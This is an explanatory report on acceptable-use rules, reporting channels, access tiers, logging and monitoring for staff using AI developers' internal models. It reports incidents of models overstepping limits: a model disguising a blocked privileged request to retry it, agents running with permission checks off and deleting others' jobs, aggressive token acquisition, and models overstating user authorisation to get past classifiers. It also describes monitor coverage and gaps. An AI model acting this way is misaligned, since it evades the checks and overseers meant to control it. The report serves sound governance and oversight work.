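# Rules and Reporting Channels for Staff Inside AI Developers: Acceptable Use of Internal Models and the Reporting of Concerns and Incidents

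## Who uses internal models, and why they need rules of their own

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also use those models in their own work. Their staff can use some models, or versions of models, that the public cannot, including models awaiting release, models the company does not intend to release, and copies of public models without some of the usual safeguards. These are *internal models*. *Staff-use rules* set out what employees and contractors may do with them. *Reporting channels* let the same people tell someone responsible when they see a danger, a breach or an accident.

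*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says a system has moved from development to internal deployment once it is operational, performing tasks and producing value for the company. In practice the two can be hard to separate, because developers can keep retraining a system while people inside the company rely on it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts publicly released models if the copy inside the company has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. This broader definition suits staff rules better, because an employee with an unfiltered copy of last year's public model may be able to do things that no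 customer can.

### Who has access

Access to internal models extends well beyond the researchers who train them. Delaney and colleagues describe internal models being used for code review, security monitoring and research. At Anthropic, Claude models write a large majority of the code that goes into production software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the risk report that Anthropic published that August. Early in 2026, Anthropic opened a first version of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to what the model's *System Card* (2026) calls "widespread internal use". A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model.

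Contractors are a much less visible group. Anthropic hires workers through data-work platforms to choose between a model's answers, evaluate its safety and try to make it misbehave. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access through the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Rules written only for employees would not cover this *extended workforce* of contractors, vendors' workers and others who work for a developer without being its employees.

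People also differ in how much access they have. Some may only send questions to a model, others may fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour), and a few may be able to reach its weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief would need to copy. Delaney and colleagues want developers to count the employees and contractors at each level of access, and to count separately those who can use versions with reduced filters.

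### What sets the internal versions apart

The developer of a public model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, runs *classifiers* (separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), and binds customers to terms of use. Any of these protections may be missing inside the company. Researchers often work with a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to comply with any request. Anthropic confirms that a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview existed during training. Developers can also vary the protections on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company released one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards in September 2026. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

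Permissions also differ. Customers reach a model through a metered interface with limited powers. Kwon and Casper write that an internal system may instead have access to the company's private code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite the standing instructions that steer the model. Much of this literature describes possible permissions rather than observed ones. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that there was no public evidence of what permissions internal systems actually had. Anthropic has since provided some, reporting that its staff used Mythos Preview quite broadly, often with more powerful access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had.

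The third difference is that staff can use more capable models before the public can, and the dates are fairly well documented. OpenAI had GPT-4 in internal use and safety testing for about six months before launching it in March 2023. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. During those six weeks, Anthropic's staff had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and almost nobody else had a tool of that kind. Because of this ability, only a limited set of partner organisations received the model when it was announced, for defensive cybersecurity work.

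Delaney and colleagues suggest that the period of internal-only use has shortened since GPT-4, and give GPT-5's three weeks of safety testing as an example. The evidence for a trend is weak. Three weeks is how long OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to the model, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that internal testing may have lasted longer.

A company may also never release a model. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than its Mythos line and did not plan to release it. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, perhaps a month of progress. Its lead is wider, 62.8% to 50.3%, on a test of how well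 a model can substitute for the company's own researchers. The Next Web adds that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Stix and colleagues had predicted that companies would keep more of their best systems to themselves, because a model that speeds up AI research is very valuable to its owner and a rival could learn from a public version. One unreleased model is weak support for that prediction, but it means that people writing staff rules cannot assume internal use is a short wait before launch.

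### Three sources of harm

Harm from an internal model can begin with a person misusing it, the model acting against its instructions, or an ordinary mistake. A control that works well against one of these may do nothing about another.

Misuse by people is part of *insider threat*, the risk that someone with authorised access misuses, steals or alters a model or company system. Delaney and colleagues argue that a capable model increases this risk because it gives a malicious insider a stronger tool and is itself worth stealing. In a less serious case in 2026, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets a program call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, the models they could reach included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Limits on what each credential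 can open should prevent such misuse, and logs of who called which model should reveal it if the limits fail, but Anthropic learned of this case from an outside tip. Anthropic says, according to The Next Web, that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that the contractors took no model weights and reached no customer data.

A model can also misbehave when the person using it has done nothing wrong. During internal testing, an early version of Mythos Preview tried to start a process with elevated permissions, and an automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, blocked it. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. The check blocked that too. Cases like this call for a technical limit on the model's actions, backed by monitoring. A rule for staff would have changed little, except perhaps by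 requiring them to leave the check switched on.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. It believes the model was pursuing the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. For the first time, the company had held a 24-hour alignment review before an internal launch, to check whether the model would behave as intended. Even so, it admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them. The trouble arose in long working sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests could not easily imitate. Staff who use a model every day will therefore encounter some failures before tests reveal them, and a company that gives staff no easy way to report what they see loses that information.

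The clearest example of an ordinary mistake is the one in The Next Web's headline. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. About 133 million exchanges passed through. Neither a conduct rule nor a log review could have caught this, because the mistake may have broken no rule and there was no log to review. A routine test should catch this kind of mistake by sending a forbidden request through each route and checking that the classifier blocks it and the log records it.

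Anthropic later screened the conversations with one of its own models, had staff read a selection, and reported finding no clearly concerning misuse. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, had not requested one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was open, did not assess the feedback platforms. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

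The boundaries between these sources are less clear than in the examples. Delaney and colleagues leave capability failures, such as faulty code from a model given a task beyond its ability, outside their guide. Anthropic's August report likewise excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code from its main scenario of model misbehaviour, and thezvi objects that such incidental harm can do just as much damage. One source can also enable another. Anthropic concedes that while the filters were off, a person seeking a biological weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. Someone who sees a server job vanish often cannot tell whether a colleague, a model or a badly worded request brought it down. It therefore seems sensible to let people report what happened and leave investigators to determine the cause.

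### Why a customer policy does not settle the matter

Some staff at major AI developers have to use models in ways that customers may not. If a developer held them to its customer terms, it would end the research it uses to find out how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's Usage Policy lists prohibited uses of its models, and the company applied it even to the partners who received Mythos Preview. But to learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a tester must ask it for that help, usually with a version that will not refuse, because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. Anthropic gave a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to participants in a trial on virology protocols and compared them with people who had an older model or no model. It also used helpful-only versions to measure how well the model could run influence operations.

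A blanket exemption for staff would be no better, because the same request can be authorised work from one person and a serious breach from another. When Anthropic screened the 133 million exchanges, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for harmful biological content. The company's own teams accounted for 757 of them, and *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Together, these two sources made up roughly 95% of the flagged transcripts, so a reviewer who judged by subject matter alone would have spent most of their time on authorised work.

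Staff rules therefore have to consider who is using a model, which version they are using, for what assigned purpose and on which system, all of which a customer policy can largely ignore. They must also cover misuse in which the content itself may be harmless. The contractors with the stolen key did wrong by using models outside their assigned work, whatever they asked. Stix and colleagues propose written internal usage policies, with levels of access based on need. Without such rules, little else governs internal use, since outsiders seldom see it and, as Kwon and Casper argue, the law covers it incompletely.

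### How a rule leads to a report

Rules for staff use of internal models may be part of an acceptable use policy, an employee handbook or a security policy. A *concern* is a staff member's good-faith report that something is unsafe, unlawful or against policy, whether or not harm has occurred. An engineer's report that a safety test has been rushed is one example. An *incident* is an event in which a model or a person caused harm, broke a limit or came close to doing so, even if nobody had worried beforehand. One occurred when an early version of Mythos Preview was asked to stop one evaluation and took down similar jobs belonging to every other user. A *reporting channel* is a defined route for reporting concerns or incidents, with a named recipient and a procedure for handling the reports.

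Suppose a contractor discovers that a credential meant for rating answers also opens an unreleased model. The staff-use rules limit the credential to assigned work, so any other use is a breach. The unexpected calls may appear in a log, or a colleague may notice them on a screen. The colleague reports the concern through the channel to a security team that can cancel the credential, preserve the records and find out who else had access. If someone has already used the model, the team also has an incident to investigate. The colleague may not recognise the breach without the rule, and the team may never learn its extent without the log. If there is no channel, the colleague may tell only a supervisor who has no power to cancel the credential.

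## What the written rules say and how they bind staff

Staff need a rule to judge whether a colleague has misused a credential. Developers keep most of these rules internal, so outsiders know about them mainly from references in other policies.

### What developers have published

The most informative of these policies is OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026). It sets out what staff should report, so it has to describe misconduct. It refers to a Behavior Spec, employee handbooks and company policies, which explain the conduct OpenAI expects of its own people, and to a Supplier Code of Conduct for outside firms. The supplier code is on OpenAI's website, but the Behavior Spec, which is separate from the Model Spec on how OpenAI's models should behave, does not appear to be public.

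OpenAI's examples of misconduct cover much of what a person could do wrong with an internal model. Under security, OpenAI lists improper system access, bypassing access controls, mishandling restricted data and taking internal information out of the company. It counts using company resources for personal purposes as theft, and this would presumably include running a private project on an unreleased model. A separate category covers breaches of laws on the safe development, testing or use of AI, and intentional breaches of OpenAI's own policies on these subjects.

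OpenAI applies the word "intentional" to breaches of AI safety policies but not to breaches of security policies. An engineer who carelessly mishandled restricted data would therefore seem to have committed misconduct, while one who carelessly skipped a required safety test might not have. But the skipped test could also count, because OpenAI's general definition of misconduct includes any conduct that violates company policy. Leniency about honest mistakes makes some sense, since people who expect punishment tend to hide them, but the wording leaves a lot to whoever judges what the engineer intended.

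A breach of an unpublished rule can still count as misconduct. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) already had a catch-all for other violations of law, regulation or company policy. The public text has no guidance on ordinary use. An employee who wanted to know whether she could paste customer data into a model under test, or connect that model to her email, would have to check unpublished documents.

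Anthropic has published more about access than about conduct. The page for its Responsible Scaling Policy includes security plans from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic planned several clearance levels, permissions set by role, and research tools that work without direct access to model weights. Anyone who needed the weights would get temporary access after justifying the request and getting an employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to teach staff about insider risk and set up a programme that encourages them to report it. It described the plans as non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

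At least one of the plans seems to have become practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists two-party approval for access to weights among ten controls that Anthropic described that month. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten. These rules cover who may access what, and a researcher with approved access would still need other rules on what she may do with the model.

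Less information is available about other developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked companies about their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public Code of Conduct and mentioned several internal policies. xAI replied that it had a policy but not a public one. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer, and neither Meta nor Microsoft is among the five companies in the published results. The questions were about reporting wrongdoing, so the answers do not show whether any of these companies has published rules on staff use of internal models. A general code of conduct seems unlikely to specify who may run a helpful-only model. The public documents from OpenAI and Anthropic described above do not amount to rules on staff use of internal models either.

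### Apollo's internal usage policy

Stix and colleagues give the fullest proposal for what the rules should contain, an "internal usage policy", in a 2025 paper for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They argue that since customers must agree to terms that prohibit dangerous misuse, staff should have to commit to comparable terms.

The proposed process begins before anyone uses the model. The company's safety framework defines *tripwires*, test results that trigger precautions the company has already committed to. An Internal Deployment Team, made up of technical and governance staff, runs the tests, applies the technical restrictions and writes a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board then decides whether the company may use the model internally. If the board approves, it writes a usage policy naming who may use the model and for what.

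Access would depend on need. Selected staff, such as security researchers, would have full access, perhaps after a security clearance, while product and sales teams would have limited access or none. Everyone would complete training before getting access. Stix and colleagues also want staff to receive a system card for the internal model, since a person can use a model every day without knowing about its dangerous abilities. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable. For example, a company might cap the share of critical code that a model can write on its own and require a review before anyone uses that code. The policy would also cover AI systems that call other AI systems, because in automated research the main user of a model may be another model.

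Stix and colleagues would prefer a board of outside experts, who have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. They suggest government officials for models that raise national security concerns. They acknowledge that an external board may fail if others can overrule or disband it, and cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board. They also suggest that the board could review internal usage daily and audit permissions regularly, especially after near misses, but outside experts are unlikely to do daily reviews. The work would probably fall to the internal team, so the people who set up the access would also be checking it.

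The proposal is also meant mainly to prevent loss of control over AI systems and to stop small groups from using them to seize power. Stix and colleagues note that the same measures could help against ordinary misuse, but apart from automatic lockouts, they say little about what should happen to an employee who breaks the policy.

Companies have since adopted some of the pieces, though it is hard to know how much the proposal influenced them. The safety frameworks of both leading developers already mentioned internal use in 2025. OpenAI's covered significant agents deployed only internally, and Anthropic's aimed to ensure safe use by its own employees. Anthropic later held the 24-hour review before the internal launch of Mythos Preview. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports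 and to approve the reviewers. Apollo's proposed board would have more power, since it would decide whether internal use could begin. Monitoring has changed more. Stix and colleagues wrote that companies did not appear to be monitoring internal use at all. By August 2026, Anthropic was monitoring most internal use of agents built on its frontier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

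The proposal would narrow permissions as models improve, but Anthropic's staff often gave Mythos Preview more powerful access than earlier models had. The reason is commercial, since a company gains most from a better model by letting more people use it for more things. Under the proposal, a developer would have to give up some of the benefit it built the model for, and companies will probably find this part the hardest to accept.

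### The parts of a complete set of rules

A complete set of rules would begin by stating which people and models it covers. OpenAI's misconduct policy applies to anyone who provides services to the company, including interns and the extended workforce, and staff-use rules should cover at least the same people. Modified copies of models are harder to cover. A researcher may fine-tune a released model until it no longer refuses anything, and a rule that covers only "unreleased models" would miss it. In its February risk report, Anthropic gives a model derived from another the same protection category as the original. Staff-use rules could adopt this as a minimum and move a copy to a stricter category if someone has removed its safeguards.

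The rules then need to state which purposes are permitted. Tying permission to assigned work seems more reliable than listing forbidden subjects, since authorised tests and misuse can involve the same subject. Prohibitions are still useful for acts that hardly any assignment would justify, such as lending a credential, switching off a log or training a private copy of a model.

Data rules have to cover what goes into a model as well as what comes out. A prompt may be logged where more people can read it than could read the original file, so an engineer who pastes in customer records may be disclosing them to colleagues with no right to see them. Outputs can be sensitive even when the prompt was not. A helpful-only model's competent answer about a pathogen needs the same protection as any other dangerous document.

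Agents, meaning models that act through software tools with limited supervision, need their own permissions. The person who starts an agent should know which credentials it may use, whether it may start other agents, and which checks nobody may turn off. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was aggressive in acquiring authentication tokens during internal pilot use, according to a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed risky behaviors when optimizing narrow goals*. A rule that an agent may use only the credentials issued for its task would at least make clear that this was a breach.

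Deadlines most often put pressure on the rules when staff seek approvals or exceptions. The approver's own work should not depend on the decision, and each exception needs an owner, a reason and an end date. Staff should know in advance what sanctions are possible and who decides on them.

### A worked example: the helpful-only model

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new internal model could help an amateur plan a biological attack, and asks for the helpful-only version. In a trial of this kind run by Anthropic, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, another had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's February risk report, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and the internet-only group scored 25%. The ratio was 2.53, somewhat below Anthropic's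 threshold of 2.8 for stronger protections. The researcher has a good reason to ask for the helpful-only version, because with a result that close, refusals could have made a dangerous model look comfortably safe.

Her request should identify the model version, the tasks, the people taking part and when she expects to finish, and explain why the standard version will not do. The approver, advised by a biosecurity specialist and someone from security, would then look for a less risky way to get the same result. She needs the model's answers but not its weights, so she can work through an interface. She may also be able to use proxy tasks, which require similar skills to the dangerous work without reproducing it. Anthropic relies on proxies in its own tests, and acknowledges that they make it harder to judge how much a model would help a real attacker.

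An approver who agrees can still keep the permission narrow. Two of Anthropic's arrangements for outsiders would adapt well. Its bug bounty programme pays hackers who find ways past its biology classifiers. They sign a confidentiality agreement, work through accounts that Anthropic can monitor, and may test only eight questions that it supplies. For large customers that need the classifiers off, Anthropic has since November 2025 exempted individual employees who demonstrably need it. The researcher's permission could likewise name each person and task, be limited to an account reserved for this work, and expire on the agreed date.

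A colleague may later ask to borrow her account for a quick check. Lending it would put them both in breach, even if the question were harmless, because the approver agreed to named people. If an early result makes a second pathogen look worth testing, she should ask for an amendment, since the approver assessed only the first. She may also want an agent to run the remaining tasks overnight, which would leave a model that refuses nothing running unsupervised. Her permission should already cover whether she may do that and what the agent may connect to. If the work overruns, the account closes until she obtains an extension.

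### How the rules bind employees and contractors

The consequences of breaking these conditions depend partly on the researcher's contract. Employment contracts commonly require staff to follow company policies, including the handbook, the security policy and any later rules for a particular model. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, presumes that employment is at will, meaning that either side can end it at any time. A company there can generally dismiss her without showing that the handbook was a contract, unless its real reason is unlawful, such as retaliation. British employees who have served a qualifying period can challenge a dismissal as unfair. A British employer would have a weaker case if the employee had never seen the rule, or if managers had ignored other people's breaches of it. Training staff and having them sign an acknowledgement before they get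 access therefore protects the company as well as the employee.

A company can suspend an employee's access to a model long before it considers dismissal. Suspension is quick and reversible and needs no finding of fault, so it suits the early hours of a case, when nobody knows whether a person or a model caused the problem. It can also do real damage to someone whose research depends on the model. The rules should identify who may suspend access and how the employee can get it back.

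Under OpenAI's published policy, an investigator reports findings to the appropriate manager, who then helps decide the outcome and any discipline. The policy contains no scale of penalties for misusing models, so an employee cannot learn from it what would happen if she bypassed an access control. It explicitly mentions dismissal only for retaliating against a colleague who raised a concern, though OpenAI's handbooks or security policies may well go further.

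Authority over contractors is divided between the developer and the vendor that employs them. OpenAI applies its policy to contractors, but a footnote adds that their employer's code may govern them instead of, or as well as, OpenAI's rules. The developer can cancel a contractor's credentials, end the engagement or drop the vendor, but only the vendor can discipline the worker as an employee. The vendor's code and contract therefore have to include the staff-use rules, along with duties to train workers and report breaches promptly. A developer cannot assume that vendors will be as careful as it would be. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted in August that many vendors with access to its feedback platforms could not have screened out even people seeking a known type of biological or chemical weapon.

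Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers punish breaches. The ai.rud.is account of Anthropic's August report covers the contractors who used the stolen key and an employee whose agent deleted many computing jobs, and it mentions no discipline in either case. This is weak evidence that none followed, because employers usually keep discipline confidential and there is little reason to include it in a risk report. A developer could publish the yearly number of breaches and the sanctions it applied without identifying anyone, which would give staff some idea of whether it enforces its rules.

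### When an agent breaks the rule

The case of the deleted jobs also raises the question of who is responsible for an agent. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted the jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent made an error while trying to clear only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

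The employee set a loose task in a sensitive place. Someone else may have written the old instructions, and ai.rud.is puts the missing checks down to nobody having revisited them. Those in charge of the cluster had allowed agents to run there without the usual controls. If this had happened at OpenAI, the employee would hardly have committed an *intentional* breach of an AI safety policy, although an investigator might still have found a breach of security policy. (OpenAI does include "agents" among its personnel, but almost certainly in the older legal sense of people who act on a company's behalf.)

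*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an AI model as a possible insider threat because, like a human insider, it can have authorised access and do harm with it, knowingly or not. Existing programmes mostly define an insider as a person, so they may miss the model. The memo recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. If a model showed that behaviour, the organisation would contain the model, revoke its authority and hold a formal review.

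Pistillo and colleagues wrote for US government agencies and their contractors, but much of what they say would also apply to an AI developer. The definition of insider risk does not require malice, so a security team could act before establishing what an agent was trying to do. The evidence is weaker than their language suggests. They call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, but acknowledge that misbehaviour in controlled adversarial tests need not recur in real use. Models also differ from people in a way that matters for staff rules, because they have no job to lose and so are not restrained, as most employees are, by fear of dismissal.

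Revoking a model's access doesn't settle whether the employee who started it did anything wrong, and the memo leaves that question open. The fairest rule would probably hold people responsible for what they controlled. The employee would answer for the task, the permissions they granted, and supervising the agent as closely as the rules required. The team that maintains shared instructions and default settings would answer for those. If the agent broke a limit anyway, the employee would then have to stop it and report it quickly. A simpler rule would hold the employee responsible for everything the agent did. That would encourage care, but it would also give people a reason to keep quiet about accidents, and in this case the company learned of the unmonitored agents only because the damage was visible.

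Records have to support this division. Stix and colleagues mention giving an AI system its own identity and access rights, as if it were a separate user, so that investigators could distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. Each identity, including those of agents started by other agents, would need a named human owner so that investigators could trace actions to a person. Anthropic appears to regard some of these cases as a design problem. In August 2026 it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

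### Whether strict rules slow safety research

All of this takes time, and it delays some people who are trying to find out whether a model is dangerous. An internal team with three weeks to test a model, as METR had with GPT-5, would lose a third of that time if it waited a week for permission. Tighter controls have already interrupted work at Anthropic. In August 2026, the company reported that it had resumed its internal cyber evaluations with new safeguards, and that some high-risk training environments would stay paused until someone could review them manually. Researchers who expect a long wait may also test only the standard model, and so underestimate what it can do.

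The usual reply is that a company can keep strict rules and grant exceptions that expire. Stix and colleagues suggest authorisations with an end date, and Anthropic planned similar temporary access to weights. The failures of 2026 lend this some support. The setting that disabled the biology classifiers on Anthropic's feedback platforms stayed in place for eleven months. If it had expired every three months, someone would have had to renew it three times, and each time could have noticed that it was affecting outside contractors. The instructions that led an agent to skip its permission checks were also left over from an earlier time. In both cases, the expiry would have had to be automatic, because people do not review an exception they have forgotten or never knew about.

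But an end date does not shorten the initial wait for approval, which is mostly what the objection concerns. Very short permissions could make matters worse by producing so many renewal requests that approvers stop reading them. Researchers would gain more from standing permission for routine tests on fixed tasks, and from an urgent route in which one authorised person can approve a request immediately and a second reviews it the next day. These measures would address much of the objection, but probably not all of it, because unusual experiments would still need a careful decision and may be the most informative. A developer could measure the problem by recording how long approvals take and how many requests researchers abandon while they wait.

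## How access limits and logs enforce the rules

If the approver grants the researcher's request for the helpful-only model, the company then relies on technical controls to keep her within the terms of her permission. It checks her identity, limits what her account can open, records what she does and reviews part of the record. Each step produces some evidence about her conduct, though often less than one might expect.

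### Signing in, access tiers and expiry

In its February risk report, Anthropic describes strict sign-in controls on its model weights, including hardware security keys, which protect against fake login pages, and a rule that only approved company devices can connect. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour. The systems also reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

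These checks tie a session to an account, a device and a location, which protects well against an outsider with a stolen password. They provide less evidence about an insider, because they do not record who was at the keyboard after sign-in or what that person intended. An API key provides even less, because anyone who holds one can use it, as the contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors did.

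The researcher's access tier then determines which models and systems her account can open. Tiers can depend on the setting as well as the person. According to thezvi, Anthropic began its internal use of Model 2 with a limited deployment in settings with better controls. That approach makes sense when a company has more doubts about the model than about its staff.

Access tiers can prevent misconduct outright, which logs cannot, but the evidence they provide is harder to interpret. A refused request might come from a thief, but it will more often come from someone who has changed teams or followed an old link. An accepted request shows only that the account had permission.

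Tiers also give the least protection against a company's most trusted staff. Anthropic designed its stronger protections for weights to stop most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but it leaves "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. It defines these as anyone, whatever their skill, who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. A researcher with temporary approval to use such a system would therefore be in the group that Anthropic does not claim it could stop. This is another reason to give the researcher testing biological risks no access to weights.

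Her approval also has an end date, which software can enforce by closing the account. Checking whether her questions belong to the tasks she described in her request is harder to automate, so a reviewer has to compare the two. Each log entry should therefore include a reference to the approval, because without it the reviewer would see only that an employee had asked a model about pathogens.

### What a log can settle

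A useful log would record her prompts, the model's answers, any actions the model took through other software, and the exact version of the model. The company should store the log where she cannot alter it. Monitoring is a separate step, in which a person or a program examines the log. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from its monitoring but still logs most of it, according to a passage of its August report quoted by thezvi. Nobody might look at such a session at the time, but an investigator could read the log later if a colleague raised a concern.

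Logs are good evidence of what an account asked for and what the model did in response, but they are poor evidence of why the person asked, and they don't cover what the person does away from the system. They can also mislead about who authorised an action. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rare cases in which the model got past safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. If a log contains a model's statement that the user approved an action, an investigator should therefore look for the user's own instruction.

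The company must also decide how long to keep the logs. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is, because a cyberattack or a weapons project can consist of many requests that each look harmless. It has caught several attacks through compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. Staff use can follow the same pattern. The researcher's questions might each fit her approved task, but fifty of them over a month might amount to a project nobody approved. For internal use, 30 days may be too short. The gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers lasted eleven months, and Anthropic could investigate it only because it still had the transcripts.

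### How much staff use Anthropic reviews

Anthropic has published figures on its monitoring. In February 2026, it used a Claude model to supervise work in Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor examined at least 10% of code edits and commands. Actual coverage was higher, because the supervisor also read the actions that led up to each one it examined. A fairly small minority of employees had opted out, including some who worked with user data that needed privacy protections the monitoring could not yet provide.

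That supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A specialist in AI control (the study of how to limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do) then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, roughly one for every 500 flags. Anthropic reported that neither the supervisor nor Anthropic's employees had found any action that would contribute significantly to the catastrophic outcomes the supervisor screened for. A flag alone was therefore very weak evidence of anything serious, and a manager who held one against an employee would nearly always have been wrong.

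By August, Anthropic had two monitors. One reads only the model's output, including the reasoning it writes before answering. The other also reads the prompt. The account by ai.rud.is shows that coverage varies greatly between kinds of use.

| Kind of internal use | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
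| Other answers with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions with a possible real effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmed use with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Any other use | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. About half of the text from the common agent software reached the second monitor at some point. These shares apply to most but not all internal users.

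The full coverage in the first row is reassuring about models because a model planning sabotage would probably have to reason about it. That reassurance depends on the model writing down its reasoning, so Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, examines opaque reasoning and secret keeping among other capabilities. Prompts are more useful for judging a person because they show what the person asked for, but Anthropic reviews prompts for a much smaller share of use.

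Low sampling rates are better at catching repeated behavior than single acts. At 0.2%, one harmful action has a 1 in 500 chance of review. If an agent takes a thousand such actions and the monitor samples each independently, it has about an 86% chance of reviewing at least one. Many breaches of staff rules are repeated, so even a small sample can help catch them. But an agent can do serious damage with one command. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all took place on the surface with 0.2% coverage.

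Anthropic also admits that its monitors miss some use of agents, in ways that a sufficiently perceptive model could predict, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitors. It removed the details from the public version of the report to keep them out of search engines and future training data. This is reasonable, but readers can't judge how serious the gaps are without the details. An outside tester also found new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

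### Monitoring a model is different from monitoring a person

The August monitors look for severe violations of the user's intent, deception of the user, sabotage of the assigned task, attempts to avoid oversight, and actions that weaken the company's security or the safety of its models. Nearly all of this is misbehaviour by a model. If an employee told an internal model to help with a private business and it did, the model would be following the user's intent, so the monitors might not flag it.

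Other systems look for misconduct by people. Anthropic's security team monitors servers and employees' devices for outside attackers and malicious insiders. Other monitors screen for particular kinds of misuse, such as work on biological weapons. Anthropic said in February that these ran on much but not all internal traffic. The researcher's session might therefore trigger the biology monitor because of its subject, even though she has permission. A colleague borrowing her account might not trigger any monitor.

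Anthropic plans to have logs of all critical AI development in one place, and to use AI to search them, by the time its models can greatly accelerate AI research. It calls this goal "eyes on everything". The search would cover "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)", according to a passage quoted by thezvi. Thezvi thinks the company is not close to completing the set of measures that includes this one.

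Anthropic's tests of its monitoring have also focused on models. In February, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. It also caught 98% to 100% of the attack transcripts in two smaller sets from outside researchers, and all five in a set of real transcripts that Anthropic had altered. These are good results, but some of the test material came from older and weaker models, and Anthropic had not tested the filter that later removed false alarms.

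In tests reported in August, the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms, according to thezvi. A reduction of that size would turn February's 10,000 weekly flags into about 54, close to the roughly 50 transcripts Anthropic's researchers now read each week. The two figures come from different versions of the system, so the match may be a coincidence. A company that can read only 50 transcripts a week has to discard nearly all the other flags, and some of those will be true alarms.

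### Human review and the response

Unlike the software, a human reviewer can look up the researcher's approval, ask the biosecurity specialist whether the questions fit the task, and ask the researcher directly. The specialists who read Anthropic's transcripts study the behaviour of models, so they may not know what a particular employee was supposed to be doing. A suspected breach by an employee should go to someone who does know, and that person should hear the employee's explanation before reaching a conclusion.

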